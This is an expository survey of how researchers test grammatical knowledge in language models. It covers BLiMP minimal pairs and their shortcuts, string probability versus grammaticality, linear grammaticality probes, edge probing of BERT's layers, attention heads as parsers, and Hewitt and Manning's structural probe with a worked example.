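Later models have improved on these scores less than their size would suggest. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) report 84.2% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3, trained on over 15 trillion tokens. A GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens, scored 80.1%. The best English score on the 2026 leaderboard of the BabyLM challenge, which limits training data to about 100 million words, was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

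The averages hide large differences between constructions. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) collected BLiMP scores from 25 papers and found that the best transformer matched or beat people in seven of eleven categories. Median scores were above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for binding (which noun a pronoun can refer to), argument structure, polarity items, quantifiers, islands, and control and raising (verbs like "try" and "seem"). Other languages can show a similar gap. In *BLiMPPI* (2026), six models averaged 88% on Dutch polarity items, against 96% on Dutch pairs from another benchmark that mostly tests agreement.

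Llama-3 70B still does poorly on some individual paradigms. One of them tests whether "only" is in the right place to allow "ever":

- Good: Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes.
- Bad: A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes.

Here Llama-3 70B is right 63.8% of the time. It scores 49.6% on a binding paradigm that pairs sentences like "It's himself that Paul blamed" with ungrammatical ones like "It's himself that blamed Paul".

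Renduchintala and Bhatia suspected that such constructions are simply rare in web text. They trained small GPT-2 models on 100 million tokens, replacing 1% of the text with generated documents that contained about 3,000 examples of one construction. They did this for each of the nine paradigms on which the model had scored below 50%, and scores improved on eight. The score for "only" rose from 20.9% to 69.4%, and the score for "It's himself that Paul blamed" rose from 37.2% to 78.9%, well above that of Llama-3 70B. About 30 examples were enough to raise the second score to 72.3%. Adding the same amount of generated text without the target construction generally did not help.

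The ninth paradigm fell slightly, from 49.0% to 46.0%. It has sentences like "The women who met Paul blamed themselves", where the wrong noun is closer to the pronoun than the right one. The small models in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) also scored low on these two types of binding, with 59% on this one and 55% on the other.

These results are good evidence that a small transformer can learn most of the difficult contrasts. They are weaker evidence that it learns the underlying rules, because the added examples followed the same syntactic pattern as the test sentences. A model could learn to favour a certain word order without learning why that order is correct.

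Leading commercial models are harder to score this way because their developers limit access to word probabilities, but researchers can instead ask the models to choose a sentence from each pair. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, gave Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna the 348 pairs from BLiMP's human validation. The models agreed with the majority of human judges on 94% to 95% of the pairs, slightly more often than panels of five people did.

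At this level, errors in the benchmark start to matter. For 19 of the 348 pairs (5.5%), no more than half of the judges chose the sentence that BLiMP labels as good. One of these pairs, "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from", split the judges evenly. Where the judges rejected BLiMP's label, the three models chose the other sentence in only 9% to 20% of pairs, while a single human judge did so in 47%. A model that scored 100% on BLiMP would therefore be matching the benchmark's labels even where English speakers reject them.

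Tang and Qu also warn against using language models to clean up such benchmarks. In BLiMP and a similar test in Quebec French, a Gemini-based filter marked some pairs as faulty even though people supported their labels. Ten smaller open models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on these pairs than on the ones the filter accepted. Deleting them would remove many of the valid items that are hard for models and inflate the models' scores.

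### Solving pairs without syntax

A more serious worry is that all 1,000 pairs in a paradigm come from one template, so a single shortcut can solve most of them. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, point out that in four of BLiMP's six subject-verb paradigms the verb is right next to its subject. In the other two, the subject always comes before a distracting noun, so "agree with the first noun" gives the correct answer. The sentences that test whether "themselves" or "herself" agrees with its noun have no distracting noun.

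They then wrote a simple rule for each paradigm, using only cues such as a word's position or whether a certain word is present. The rules averaged 84.35% on BLiMP, about the same as Llama-3 70B, and solved 14 paradigms perfectly.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote each rule after looking at the paradigm it was meant to solve, whereas a language model isn't told which contrast is being tested. To use such shortcuts, it would have to learn dozens of them from ordinary text and apply the right one each time. The 5-gram model in the table, a simple model that did learn from text, reached only 61.2%. So the 84% shows that BLiMP does not require syntax, but it does not show that language models solve it without syntax.

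The criticism applies more strongly to small models. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained 5-gram models of either words or parts of speech on speech to children. At least one of these models beat BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on the same text, on about a third of BLiMP's paradigms.

One of BLiMP's results seems likely to reflect a shortcut. After "Brett knew what many waiters", the verb "find" must have no object, because "what" already supplies one. After "Brett knew that many waiters", it needs an object. Warstadt and colleagues found that the models mostly succeeded when the bad sentence had "what" and a superfluous object, and failed when it had "that" and no object. A model that simply favoured "that" over "what" would produce exactly this pattern, and its failures would be hidden if BLiMP included only the first type of pair.

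As an alternative, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend LI-Adger, a set of examples from a linguistics journal and a syntax textbook. It has 519 types of sentence, with eight plausible sentences of each type, each rated by many people. Changing the words while keeping the structure affected the neural models more than it affected people. Within a type, people's ratings varied by 0.29 standard deviations on average, while the scores of the most consistent model varied by 0.45.

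### Probable sentences and grammatical ones

Even with better test sentences, probability might be the wrong thing to measure. In 1957 Noam Chomsky observed that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, although nobody would have had a reason to say it, while "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not. He argued that ranking word strings by how closely they resemble normal English would mix grammatical and ungrammatical ones throughout the list. The nonce sentences of Gulordava and colleagues are named after this example.

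Critics of language models have built on this point. The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that the distinction between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models. Evelina Leivada and colleagues objected to the use of pairs in 2024, on the grounds that people can judge a sentence by itself, so a model that needs a second sentence for comparison already differs from people. If probability reflected grammar, grammatical sentences should fall above some threshold and ungrammatical ones below it.

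Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, reply that probability can be informative without being the same thing as grammaticality. They start from how a sentence gets into a body of text. Someone has a message m to express, and either follows the grammar (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s adds up all the ways it could have come about:

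P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m), summed over every message m and both values of g

They then make some simplifying assumptions. Each message has exactly one grammatical wording. Errors are rare, with a small probability ε that is about the same for every message, and an error usually produces a string close to the correct one. Nearly all the probability of a grammatical sentence s then comes from people who meant its message m* and expressed it correctly:

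log P(s) ≈ log P(m*)

An ungrammatical string s′ that is one error away comes mostly from people who meant the same thing and made a slip:

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m*) + log ε + log A

Here A is roughly constant and depends mainly on how many different slips are possible. Subtracting the second line from the first removes the message:

log P(s) − log P(s′) ≈ −log ε − log A

If people make an error in one sentence out of 100, and ten different errors are equally likely, the correct sentence should be about 1,000 times as probable as any one faulty version, whether the message is common or bizarre. By this argument, the model should make "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" more probable than "Colorless green ideas sleeps furiously", but not necessarily more probable than an ungrammatical sentence about the weather.

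### When the messages differ

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem of unequal messages with eight strings, made by choosing "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. GPT-2 assigned these three higher probabilities on average than the five ungrammatical strings. But people on Earth talk about one particular moon far more often than about several, and GPT-2 also tended to assign higher probabilities to strings with "moon" than to strings with "moons". As a result, it assigned "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge".

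A careful test of agreement should change the verb and leave the noun alone. "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" differ by only one letter, but they may not be a fair comparison, because a reader would probably take "The moon emerge" as a slip for "The moon emerges". The ungrammatical sentence therefore suggests a more common message than the grammatical one. Pairing "The moon emerge" with "The moon emerges" keeps the message the same.

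Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from their account and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and Llama-3 70B for English and two similar models for Chinese.

1. **The two sentences in a pair should have related probabilities.** If probability depended only on grammar, every ungrammatical string would get almost none. Instead, a bad sentence with a likely message should be more probable than a bad sentence with an unlikely one. The log probabilities of the good and bad sentences were strongly correlated in both languages, and the correlation was generally weaker when the two sentences were less similar in meaning.
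2. **Larger differences in log probability should go with larger differences in human ratings.** They did, in both languages. The link should also weaken as the meanings drift apart, which happened in English but not clearly in Chinese.
3. **Without pairing, probability should separate good sentences from bad ones poorly.** Hu and colleagues put all the English sentences together and measured how often a random grammatical sentence would outscore a random ungrammatical one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. No model scored above 0.75, even after corrections for sentence length and word frequency. The same models were right on about 80% of the pairs.

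Leivada and colleagues had counted the third result against language models, but here it follows from the theory. No threshold on raw probability could separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical strings. There are infinitely many grammatical sentences, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so some must be less probable than any given ungrammatical string.

This is a good defence of minimal pairs as a method, but a weaker answer to Katzir's objection. The account describes the probabilities of text, so any model that estimates those probabilities well should show the same three patterns, even if it doesn't track grammaticality separately from likelihood.

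### Asking for a verdict

Another way to test a model is to ask it whether a sentence is grammatical, since probability also reflects things other than grammar. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues did this with three models in 2023 and reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias towards "yes".

Hu and colleagues argue that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical tests more than its knowledge of grammar. The model must also know what "grammatical" means and be able to answer questions truthfully. A model that had never seen that word could know as much about sentence structure as one that passes, and still fail. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy for the conclusion that such questions systematically underestimate what models know about grammar.

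Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Explain-then-Process*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason about which sentence in the popsicle pair was better. The model paraphrased both, decided that both were grammatical, and chose the wrong one because it seemed clearer. The paraphrases had lost the position of "only", which is what the pair tests.

Scheinberg and colleagues then gave models a short explanation of the relevant rule, written by the same model or another one. On the BLiMP paradigms that GPT-4o found hardest, it averaged 90.2% with the right explanation and 75.8% with an explanation of an unrelated rule. Accuracy on binding improved by only three points. A model therefore sometimes gives a wrong verdict because it did not apply a rule it could use when reminded.

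Newer models give much better verdicts, but the results still depend on the form of the question. In Tang and Qu's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the human majority on 94% of pairs when it chose between two sentences. When it rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5, its ratings favoured the majority's choice in only 83% of pairs. For GPT-6 Luna the figures were 94% and 81%. Verdicts could also overstate these models' grammatical ability. A model trained on many syntax textbooks might identify an island violation from the textbook rule, which would reveal little about how it processes ordinary sentences.

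### A direction for grammaticality

Another option is to look for the distinction in the model's vectors. If a model represents grammaticality separately from likelihood, grammatical and ungrammatical sentences should lie in different regions of its vector space, even when they are equally probable. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for such a difference in 25 left-to-right models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen3 families.

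The probe is about the simplest possible. It uses the last layer's vector for each sentence's final punctuation mark, which can contain information from every word in the sentence. The average vector of the grammatical sentences minus the average of the ungrammatical ones gives a single direction, θ. The probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if θ · x > 0, where x is the sentence's vector after centring. It has no other parameters to learn, so a good score owes little to the power of the probe.

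They first computed θ from LI-Adger and tested it on BLiMP, so the probe could not benefit from BLiMP's templates. They counted the probe as successful on a paradigm if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points. The probe succeeded on 13% of the 67 paradigms for the smallest model and 94% for the largest, Qwen3-14B. For every model except the smallest, it succeeded on at least 27.

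The five-point threshold is low, so a probe can pass while getting many sentences wrong. In a later experiment, the five models with the strongest signals averaged about 67% on English sentences. When the probe judged one sentence at a time, it was generally less accurate than a comparison of string probabilities, but its task is harder because it scores each sentence without access to the other. Li and Kim therefore also used it on pairs, counting a pair as correct if the grammatical sentence scored higher along θ. In small models, this version was up to 13.4 points worse than comparing probabilities. The gap shrank as models grew, and in some of the larger ones the probe was up to 6.9 points better. Each method was better on certain paradigms across nearly all the models, so neither can replace the other.

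A direction fitted to one construction also worked on others. Li and Kim took 40 paradigms in which they could mark the word where the bad sentence becomes ungrammatical, computed a direction from each, and tested every direction on all 40. Directions fitted to the final token succeeded in 56% of the combinations on average, and leaving out tests within the same category lowered this by only about two points. Accuracy was 6.6% higher within a category, so part of the signal is specific to the type of error. The probes also worked at the word where the error appears, but not at the word before it, when both versions could still be grammatical.

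To test whether the probe was detecting probability rather than grammaticality, they fitted it to examples in which all the grammatical sentences came from the least probable fifth and all the ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would learn from these examples that improbable sentences are grammatical, and would then fail on new sentences. But accuracy fell by no more than 3.2 points in any model. This is the best evidence so far against the claim that language models don't distinguish between probable and grammatical sentences.

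They ran similar checks for plausibility, truth and other qualities that can make a sentence seem better or worse:

- **Transfer.** Probes fitted to grammar succeeded on 11% of tests of these other qualities, and probes fitted to the other qualities did about as well on grammar. The overlap is small but real.
- **Nonsense.** Directions fitted to plausible sentences were only about one point less accurate on implausible ones. A probe that detected any kind of oddness would have done badly, because both sentences in each implausible pair are odd.
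- **Removal.** Li and Kim subtracted from θ the part that it shared with the other qualities, and the results hardly changed. When they subtracted the part that it shared with other grammar probes, performance fell to chance.

Li and Kim did not test whether altering the vectors along θ would change the models' predictions. They also did not connect the direction to parse trees, so it isn't clear whether a sentence falls on the ungrammatical side because the model did not find a structure for it.

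In the last experiment, they fitted probes to English and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese, using five of the models with the strongest signals. In the two Llama models, which had learned from multilingual text, English probes succeeded almost as often as probes fitted to the language being tested. English probes succeeded much less often in Qwen3-4B and the older OLMo model, although both models distinguished good sentences from bad ones in those languages. A model can therefore represent grammaticality in several languages without using the same direction for all of them.

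## Edge probing: reading grammatical labels from word vectors

Li and Kim's direction gives one result for a whole sentence, but a parse also records which words belong together and what role each one has. Edge probing tests whether word vectors contain this information. An edge is a link in a graph, such as the link between a word and its head in a dependency tree. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method and used it to compare ELMo, BERT and other models.

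### How the probe works

The researcher starts with a sentence, one or two spans (words or phrases) marked in it, and the correct label for them from an annotated corpus. The procedure then has four steps:

1. The frozen language model processes the sentence, and the researcher saves the vectors from every layer.
2. The probe mixes the layers into one vector for each token i: hᵢ = γ Σₖ sₖ hᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾. Here hᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the vector from layer k, the weights sₖ are positive and add up to 1, and γ is a scaling factor. The probe learns γ and the weights separately for each task.
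3. The probe shrinks each vector to 256 numbers and takes a weighted average within each span, which leaves one vector per span.
4. A small two-layer network takes the span vectors and gives a probability for every possible label.

The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must come from those vectors.

The dependency labels come from a Universal Dependencies treebank, so in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the subject link joins "keys" to "table", not to "are". The probe receives the vectors for "keys" and "table" and should choose "nominal subject". If each word had the same vector in every sentence, the probe could not tell this example from "the table with the keys", where "keys" also depends on "table" but only modifies it. Semantic role labelling, another of the tasks, does link the subject to "are". It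 pairs the span "are" with the span "the keys to the cabinet", and the label is the role that the phrase plays for the verb.

### What context adds

Tenney and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on each model's context-free word vectors to find out how much a probe can guess without context. For example, "the" is nearly always a determiner, so a probe can usually label it without context. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the probe's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. GPT, the 2018 predecessor of GPT-2, is a left-to-right transformer with 12 layers. The BERT scores are for the larger version.

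| Task | Example of a correct label | ELMo, no context | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "brand" is a noun | 90.4 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | "is a global brand" is a verb phrase | 69.1 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | In "Atmosphere is always fun", "atmosphere" is the subject of "fun" | 80.4 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 95.4 |
| Named entities | "Disney" is an organisation | 92.0 | 95.6 | 92.5 | 96.5 |
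| Semantic roles | In "Mary pushed John", Mary is the pusher | 74.1 | 90.1 | 89.7 | 92.3 |
| Proto-roles | Mary is aware of the pushing | 80.1 | 84.8 | 83.1 | 85.8 |
| Relations | A burst and water pressure are effect and cause | 55.7 | 77.8 | 81.0 | 82.4 |
| Coreference | "Disney" and a later "it" are the same thing | 75.3 | 84.0 | 86.3 | 91.4 |
| Hard coreference | In "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", "they" are the characters | 54.3 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 61.4 |

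With ELMo, context added 13 to 16 points on constituents, dependencies and semantic roles, but under 5 on proto-roles and nothing on the hard coreference items. Within semantic roles, context added 19.0 points for core roles (roughly, who did what to whom), which follow syntax closely, but 8.8 points for roles such as purpose and cause. Tenney and colleagues concluded that contextual vectors encode syntax more than higher-level meaning.

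The contrast is weaker in BERT, where context raised the coreference score from 75.7 to 91.4, about as large a gain as on dependencies. ELMo's 22-point gain on relations is a less clear exception, because many of those items contain an easy clue, such as the word "caused", which usually signals cause and effect. A probe that also had an unordered list of the sentence's words achieved more than 70% of ELMo's gain.

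A high score on the syntactic tasks is also limited evidence of sentence structure, because most labels depend on nearby words. When Tenney and colleagues let the context-free probe see two neighbouring words on each side, it closed 79% of the gap to ELMo on average across the tasks, and the whole gap on constituents. Links between distant words are better evidence, and ELMo had a clear advantage on them. Its dependency score fell by only 7 points between adjacent words and words with eight others between them, while the scores of the window probes fell steeply. An ELMo with random weights above its word layer also did worse than the trained one at long distances. Overall, training accounted for over 70% of ELMo's gain from context, and the random network achieved the rest.

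### Do BERT's layers form a pipeline?

For GPT and BERT, mixing all the layers scored 1 to 3 points higher on average than using the top layer with the context-free vectors, so the useful information was often in the middle of the network. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) then examined which layers matter for which task. The title refers to older language software that worked in stages, first tagging parts of speech, then parsing the sentence, and then identifying entities, semantic roles and coreference.

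They used two measures. One is the average layer according to the mixing weights, Σₖ k · sₖ, which they call the centre of gravity. It shows which layers a probe relies on when it can use all of them. The other comes from cumulative scoring, which trains a series of probes. The probe for layer k can use that layer and every layer below it. If Fₖ is its F1 score, the gain from adding layer k is Δₖ = Fₖ − Fₖ₋₁, and

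expected layer = Σₖ k · Δₖ / Σₖ Δₖ, summed from layer 1 to the top.

Suppose a probe scores 70 on context-free vectors, then 80, 86 and 90 as it gets access to layers 1, 2 and 3 in turn. The gains are 10, 6 and 4, so the expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 4) / 20 = 1.7. This is roughly the average layer at which the probe first gets an item right, leaving out items that need no context and items it never gets right.

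In both sizes of BERT, the order of the tasks from lower to higher layers was roughly the traditional one: parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, coreference. Gains on proto-roles and relations were spread over nearly all the layers. In the 24-layer BERT, most gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were largest in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suspected that shallow cues are enough to label many examples in the early layers and that harder examples need more layers.

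The order holds on average, but individual sentences often depart from it. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", probes on the lower layers labelled "Toronto" as a place. Probes on higher layers identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked", and the entity label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after that. Information about meaning seems to have corrected a more basic label, which could not happen in a strict pipeline.

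### Objections to the pipeline

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) tested the claim statistically. Expected layer followed the traditional order closely, with a correlation of 0.93, but the correlation for centre of gravity was only 0.32, which could easily be due to chance.

Niu and colleagues also objected to the expected layer as a measure. If a task's gains are spread evenly over 24 layers, its expected layer is 12.5, even though nothing special happens in the middle. A task with gains concentrated near the bottom has a much lower expected layer. A high expected layer can therefore mean that the information is spread out rather than that it appears late. The tasks at the end of the traditional order had the most spread-out gains, and all eight tasks had their largest gain within the first four layers. Niu and colleagues concluded that the data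 fit another account equally well, in which syntax and meaning are processed in parallel throughout the network and meaning is more evenly distributed.

Their own probe, GridLoc, learns which layers and words to use for each sentence. They ran it on ten other tasks with 20 random starting points. Surface properties such as sentence length were clearly lowest in the network, but the order of syntactic and semantic tasks was close to random (a rank correlation of 0.13, where 1 would be a perfect order). The layer GridLoc relied on most also varied between sentences and between starting points. The word it relied on most was much more stable, and for subject number it was the subject noun.

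This second result is weak evidence because three of the five "semantic" tasks were tense, subject number and object number. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that these are arguably grammatical, so they could well share layers with syntax. The objection to expected layer is more serious because it applies to the original tasks. It leaves some support for the claim that syntax tends to be readable in earlier layers than meaning, but little support for separate stages.

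The layer where a probe easily reads a property may not be the layer where that property matters most to the model's predictions. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed a property from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how much worse BERT predicted words. A standard probe could read part of speech at every layer with over 80% accuracy, but when the input words were visible, removing it hurt word prediction most at layer 11 of 12.

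### Layers in newer models

Later work mostly supports gradual change across layers rather than separate stages. Graichen and colleagues compared 56 probing studies and found that the middle layers were most often the best place to read syntax. The studies usually described the signal as stronger in those layers rather than absent from the others. But 58% of the results in the review concern BERT and its close relatives, so the pattern may partly reflect one family of models.

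*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained probes on 25 newer models. Word identity was easiest to read in the early layers, while a linear probe could read inflection, such as number or tense, at every layer. Probes can also identify the unstated subject of a verb. In "John promised Mary to leave", John is the one leaving, although Mary is nearer to the verb. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) found that probes on Qwen3 models could still identify the right person in the final layers, though its test had only 48 items in three languages.

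The largest model in this line of work is DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) measured how similar the model's vectors are for matched sentences, rather than using edge probing. Some pairs had the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Other pairs were paraphrases. On a scale where unrelated sentences score 0 and a perfect match scores 1, the pairs with shared syntax stayed above 0.7 in every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the first layers and highest in the central layers.

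Acevedo and colleagues then averaged the vectors of sentences with the same sequence and removed that average from each sentence's vector. A linear probe's best accuracy at identifying the sequence fell from 85% to 10%. The share of sentences whose correct paraphrase was among the three nearest sentences rose from 85% to 90%. When they instead removed a meaning component, computed by averaging over translations, the paraphrase score fell to 66% and the probe's accuracy stayed at 85%.

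So meaning seems to build up after syntax is available, as the pipeline claim predicts, but syntax also remains in the vectors. However, the sentences had at most ten words, and a sequence of parts of speech does not determine a parse tree. For example, "She opened the box with a knife" has the same sequence as "He read the book about a king", but their trees differ, because the last three words modify "opened" in the first sentence and "book" in the second.

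### Attention heads that follow grammatical links

Researchers can also look for grammatical information in a transformer's attention heads. Each layer has several heads, which control how much each word's new vector draws on every other word. A head computes two vectors for each word, a query q and a key k. The weight that word i gives to word j is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ), and the weights for each word i add up to 1. The smaller BERT has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in total.

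Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested each attention head as a parser. For every word, they took the word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction of its grammatical partner, which requires no trained probe. They checked the predictions against parses of *Wall Street Journal* text and compared them with a rule that always picks a fixed position, such as the next word. The table shows the best head for several kinds of grammatical link.

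| Link | Example | Layer | Best attention head | Fixed position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | **the** **keys** | 8 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Object and verb | **lost** the **keys** | 8 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | **was** quickly **stolen** | 4 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Possessive and noun | **her** old **keys** | 7 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Preposition and its object | **to** the **cabinet** | 9 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
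| Two nouns in a compound | **car** **keys** | 4 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject and verb | the **keys** **opened** it | 8 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All links | | 7 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Choosing the best of 144 heads for each link gives BERT some advantage over the fixed rule, but gaps of 40 points are too large to be luck. The head for objects also seems to be specialised. When a word isn't a noun, the head puts most of its weight on the marker that separates passages. Clark and colleagues found signs that attention to this marker has little effect on BERT's output, and they suggest that heads attend to it to do nothing when their link doesn't apply.

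The result for subjects is the most relevant to agreement, but it is one of the weaker ones. BERT chose the right verb form in at least 96% of Goldberg's Wikipedia sentences, so it probably doesn't rely on this one head to find the subject. The order of the layers doesn't fit a strict pipeline, because the best head for coreference, which picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, is in layer 5, an earlier layer than those of the heads for determiners and objects.

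No single attention head came close to a full parse, and the best one found the correct head word for only about a third of all words. Clark and colleagues therefore trained a probe to combine all 144 attention heads, and it found the correct head word for 61% of words. A small network that used fixed word vectors and the distances between words, but no attention, did only slightly worse, at 58%. A probe that used both attention and fixed word vectors reached 77%. The same probe scored 30% with a BERT whose layers had random weights, so most of the information it used from the attention weights came from training.

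### Correct links and whole trees

Even a perfect edge-probing score would not show whether the vectors contain a parse tree. In the dependency task, the probe is given two words that are truly linked and only has to predict the link's label. It never has to find a word's head, and because its examples include no false links, it never learns to recognise that two words are unconnected. A probe that correctly labels "keys" as the subject of "table" might give the same label to "cabinet" and "table" if it were given that pair.

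Attention heads link each word to another word, but they do so separately for each word. In "the keys to the cabinet", one head might link "keys" to "cabinet" and another might link "cabinet" to "keys". Each link looks plausible alone, but together they form a loop, which a tree cannot contain.

A low error rate on single links can also leave most sentences with at least one mistake. If a method got 95% of links right and its errors were independent, it would get every link right in only about 36% of sentences with 20 links. A test for whole trees has to cover all the words of a sentence together, as Hewitt and Manning did by predicting the tree distance between every pair of words.

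## Measuring parse-tree distance with a linear map

The structural probe of Hewitt and Manning is a linear map trained to approximate the parse-tree distance between every two words of a sentence. The same map is used for all sentences, so any difference between the trees it gives for two sentences must come from their word vectors.

### From vectors to a tree

Let hᵢ be the vector that a frozen language model computes for word i, with m numbers (1,024 in the larger BERT). The probe is a matrix B with k rows and m columns, so Bhᵢ is a vector of k numbers. The hypothesis is that there is one matrix B for which

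‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(wᵢ, wⱼ)

for every pair of words in every sentence. On the right is the tree distance between the two words. On the left is the squared distance between their mapped vectors, which is the sum of the squares of the numbers in B(hᵢ − hⱼ). The map is there because a word's vector also contains its meaning, position and much else, all of which affect the distance between unmapped vectors. B can discard what doesn't help and stretch what does.

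Training looks for the B that minimises

Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | d(wᵢ, wⱼ) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

where s runs over the parsed training sentences and |s| is the number of words in s. The absolute value is essential. Without it, distances that are too large would cancel out distances that are too small, and training could lower the total forever by making every distance larger. (The formula in the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* omits it.) The division by |s|² stops long sentences from dominating, since a sentence of 10 words has 100 ordered pairs and a sentence of 40 words has 1,600.

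To parse a new sentence, the researcher computes the squared distance between every pair of words and finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to build it is to go through the pairs from closest to farthest and link each pair unless a chain of earlier links already joins the two words. The result is always a tree, so it can't contain the loops that arise when attention heads are used to choose a partner for each word separately. The usual score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of the true tree's links that the recovered tree contains.

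### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked much better than ordinary ones but left open why. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) gave a geometric explanation in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*.

Ordinary distance can't exactly reproduce the distances in even a small tree, such as a verb with three dependents. Each dependent is one link from the verb and two links from each of the others. If two points are each 1 unit from the verb and 2 units from each other, they must lie on opposite sides of the verb, on a straight line through it. The third dependent would have to be opposite both of the others, which is possible only if those two are at the same point, no matter how many dimensions the space has. Ordinary distance can exactly reproduce only trees that are simple chains.

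Any parse tree can be laid out so that the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. Starting from the root, each link becomes a step of length one, perpendicular to the steps for all the other links. The path between two words d links apart then consists of d perpendicular unit steps, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between the words is d. A sentence of n words has n − 1 links, so this layout takes n − 1 dimensions. Coenen and colleagues also proved that for any power of distance below 2, at least one tree has no exact fit. Powers above 2 do allow an exact fit for every tree, but Coenen and colleagues knew of no simple way to describe the layout.

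A network could come close to this layout just by placing each word at its head's position plus a random step of about one unit, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In 1,024 dimensions, the squared distance between words three links apart would typically differ from 3 by only about 0.13.

This makes the layout plausible but doesn't show that BERT uses it. When Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's map to the larger BERT, the average squared length of a link ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation, rather than equalling 1. They suggested that these systematic differences may be information that BERT's vectors contain and a standard dependency tree does not.

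### A worked example

In "The keys to the cabinet rust", the verb comes right after "cabinet", which is not its subject. Under the Penn Treebank analysis, "rust" is the root and "keys" depends on it. "The" and "to" depend on "keys", "cabinet" depends on "to", and the second "the" depends on "cabinet". The tree has five links, so the exact layout needs five dimensions. In the table, "rust" is at the origin and each link has its own coordinate.

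| Word | Head | Coordinates | Squared distance to "rust" | Linear distance to "rust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | keys | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 5 |
| keys | rust | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 4 |
| to | keys | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| the | cabinet | (1, 0, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| cabinet | to | (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| rust | (root) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

"Cabinet" is next to "rust" but at squared distance 3 from it, while "keys" is four words away from "rust" and at squared distance 1. (Universal Dependencies would put "cabinet" at 2, because it links "cabinet" directly to "keys".) The same arithmetic works for any pair of words. Subtracting the vector for "cabinet" from the vector for the first "The" gives (0, 1, −1, −1, 0), whose squared length is 3, matching the three links in the path "The"–"keys"–"to"–"cabinet".

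A real probe only approximates these distances. If its errors put "rust" slightly closer to "cabinet" than to "keys", the spanning tree could link "rust" to "cabinet" instead. With the other four links correct, the UUAS would be 4/5, or 80%. A UUAS is hard to interpret without a baseline, because linking each word to the next, without using any grammar, would still get three of the five links right.

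### Finding the root

Because distances don't show which word in a link is the head, Hewitt and Manning trained a separate probe for depth, the number of links between a word and the root. Training fits a matrix B so that ‖Bhᵢ‖² matches the depth of word i. The loss is again an absolute difference, but divided by |s| because there is one depth per word. The word with the smallest predicted depth is taken as the root, and the deeper word in each link is taken as the dependent.

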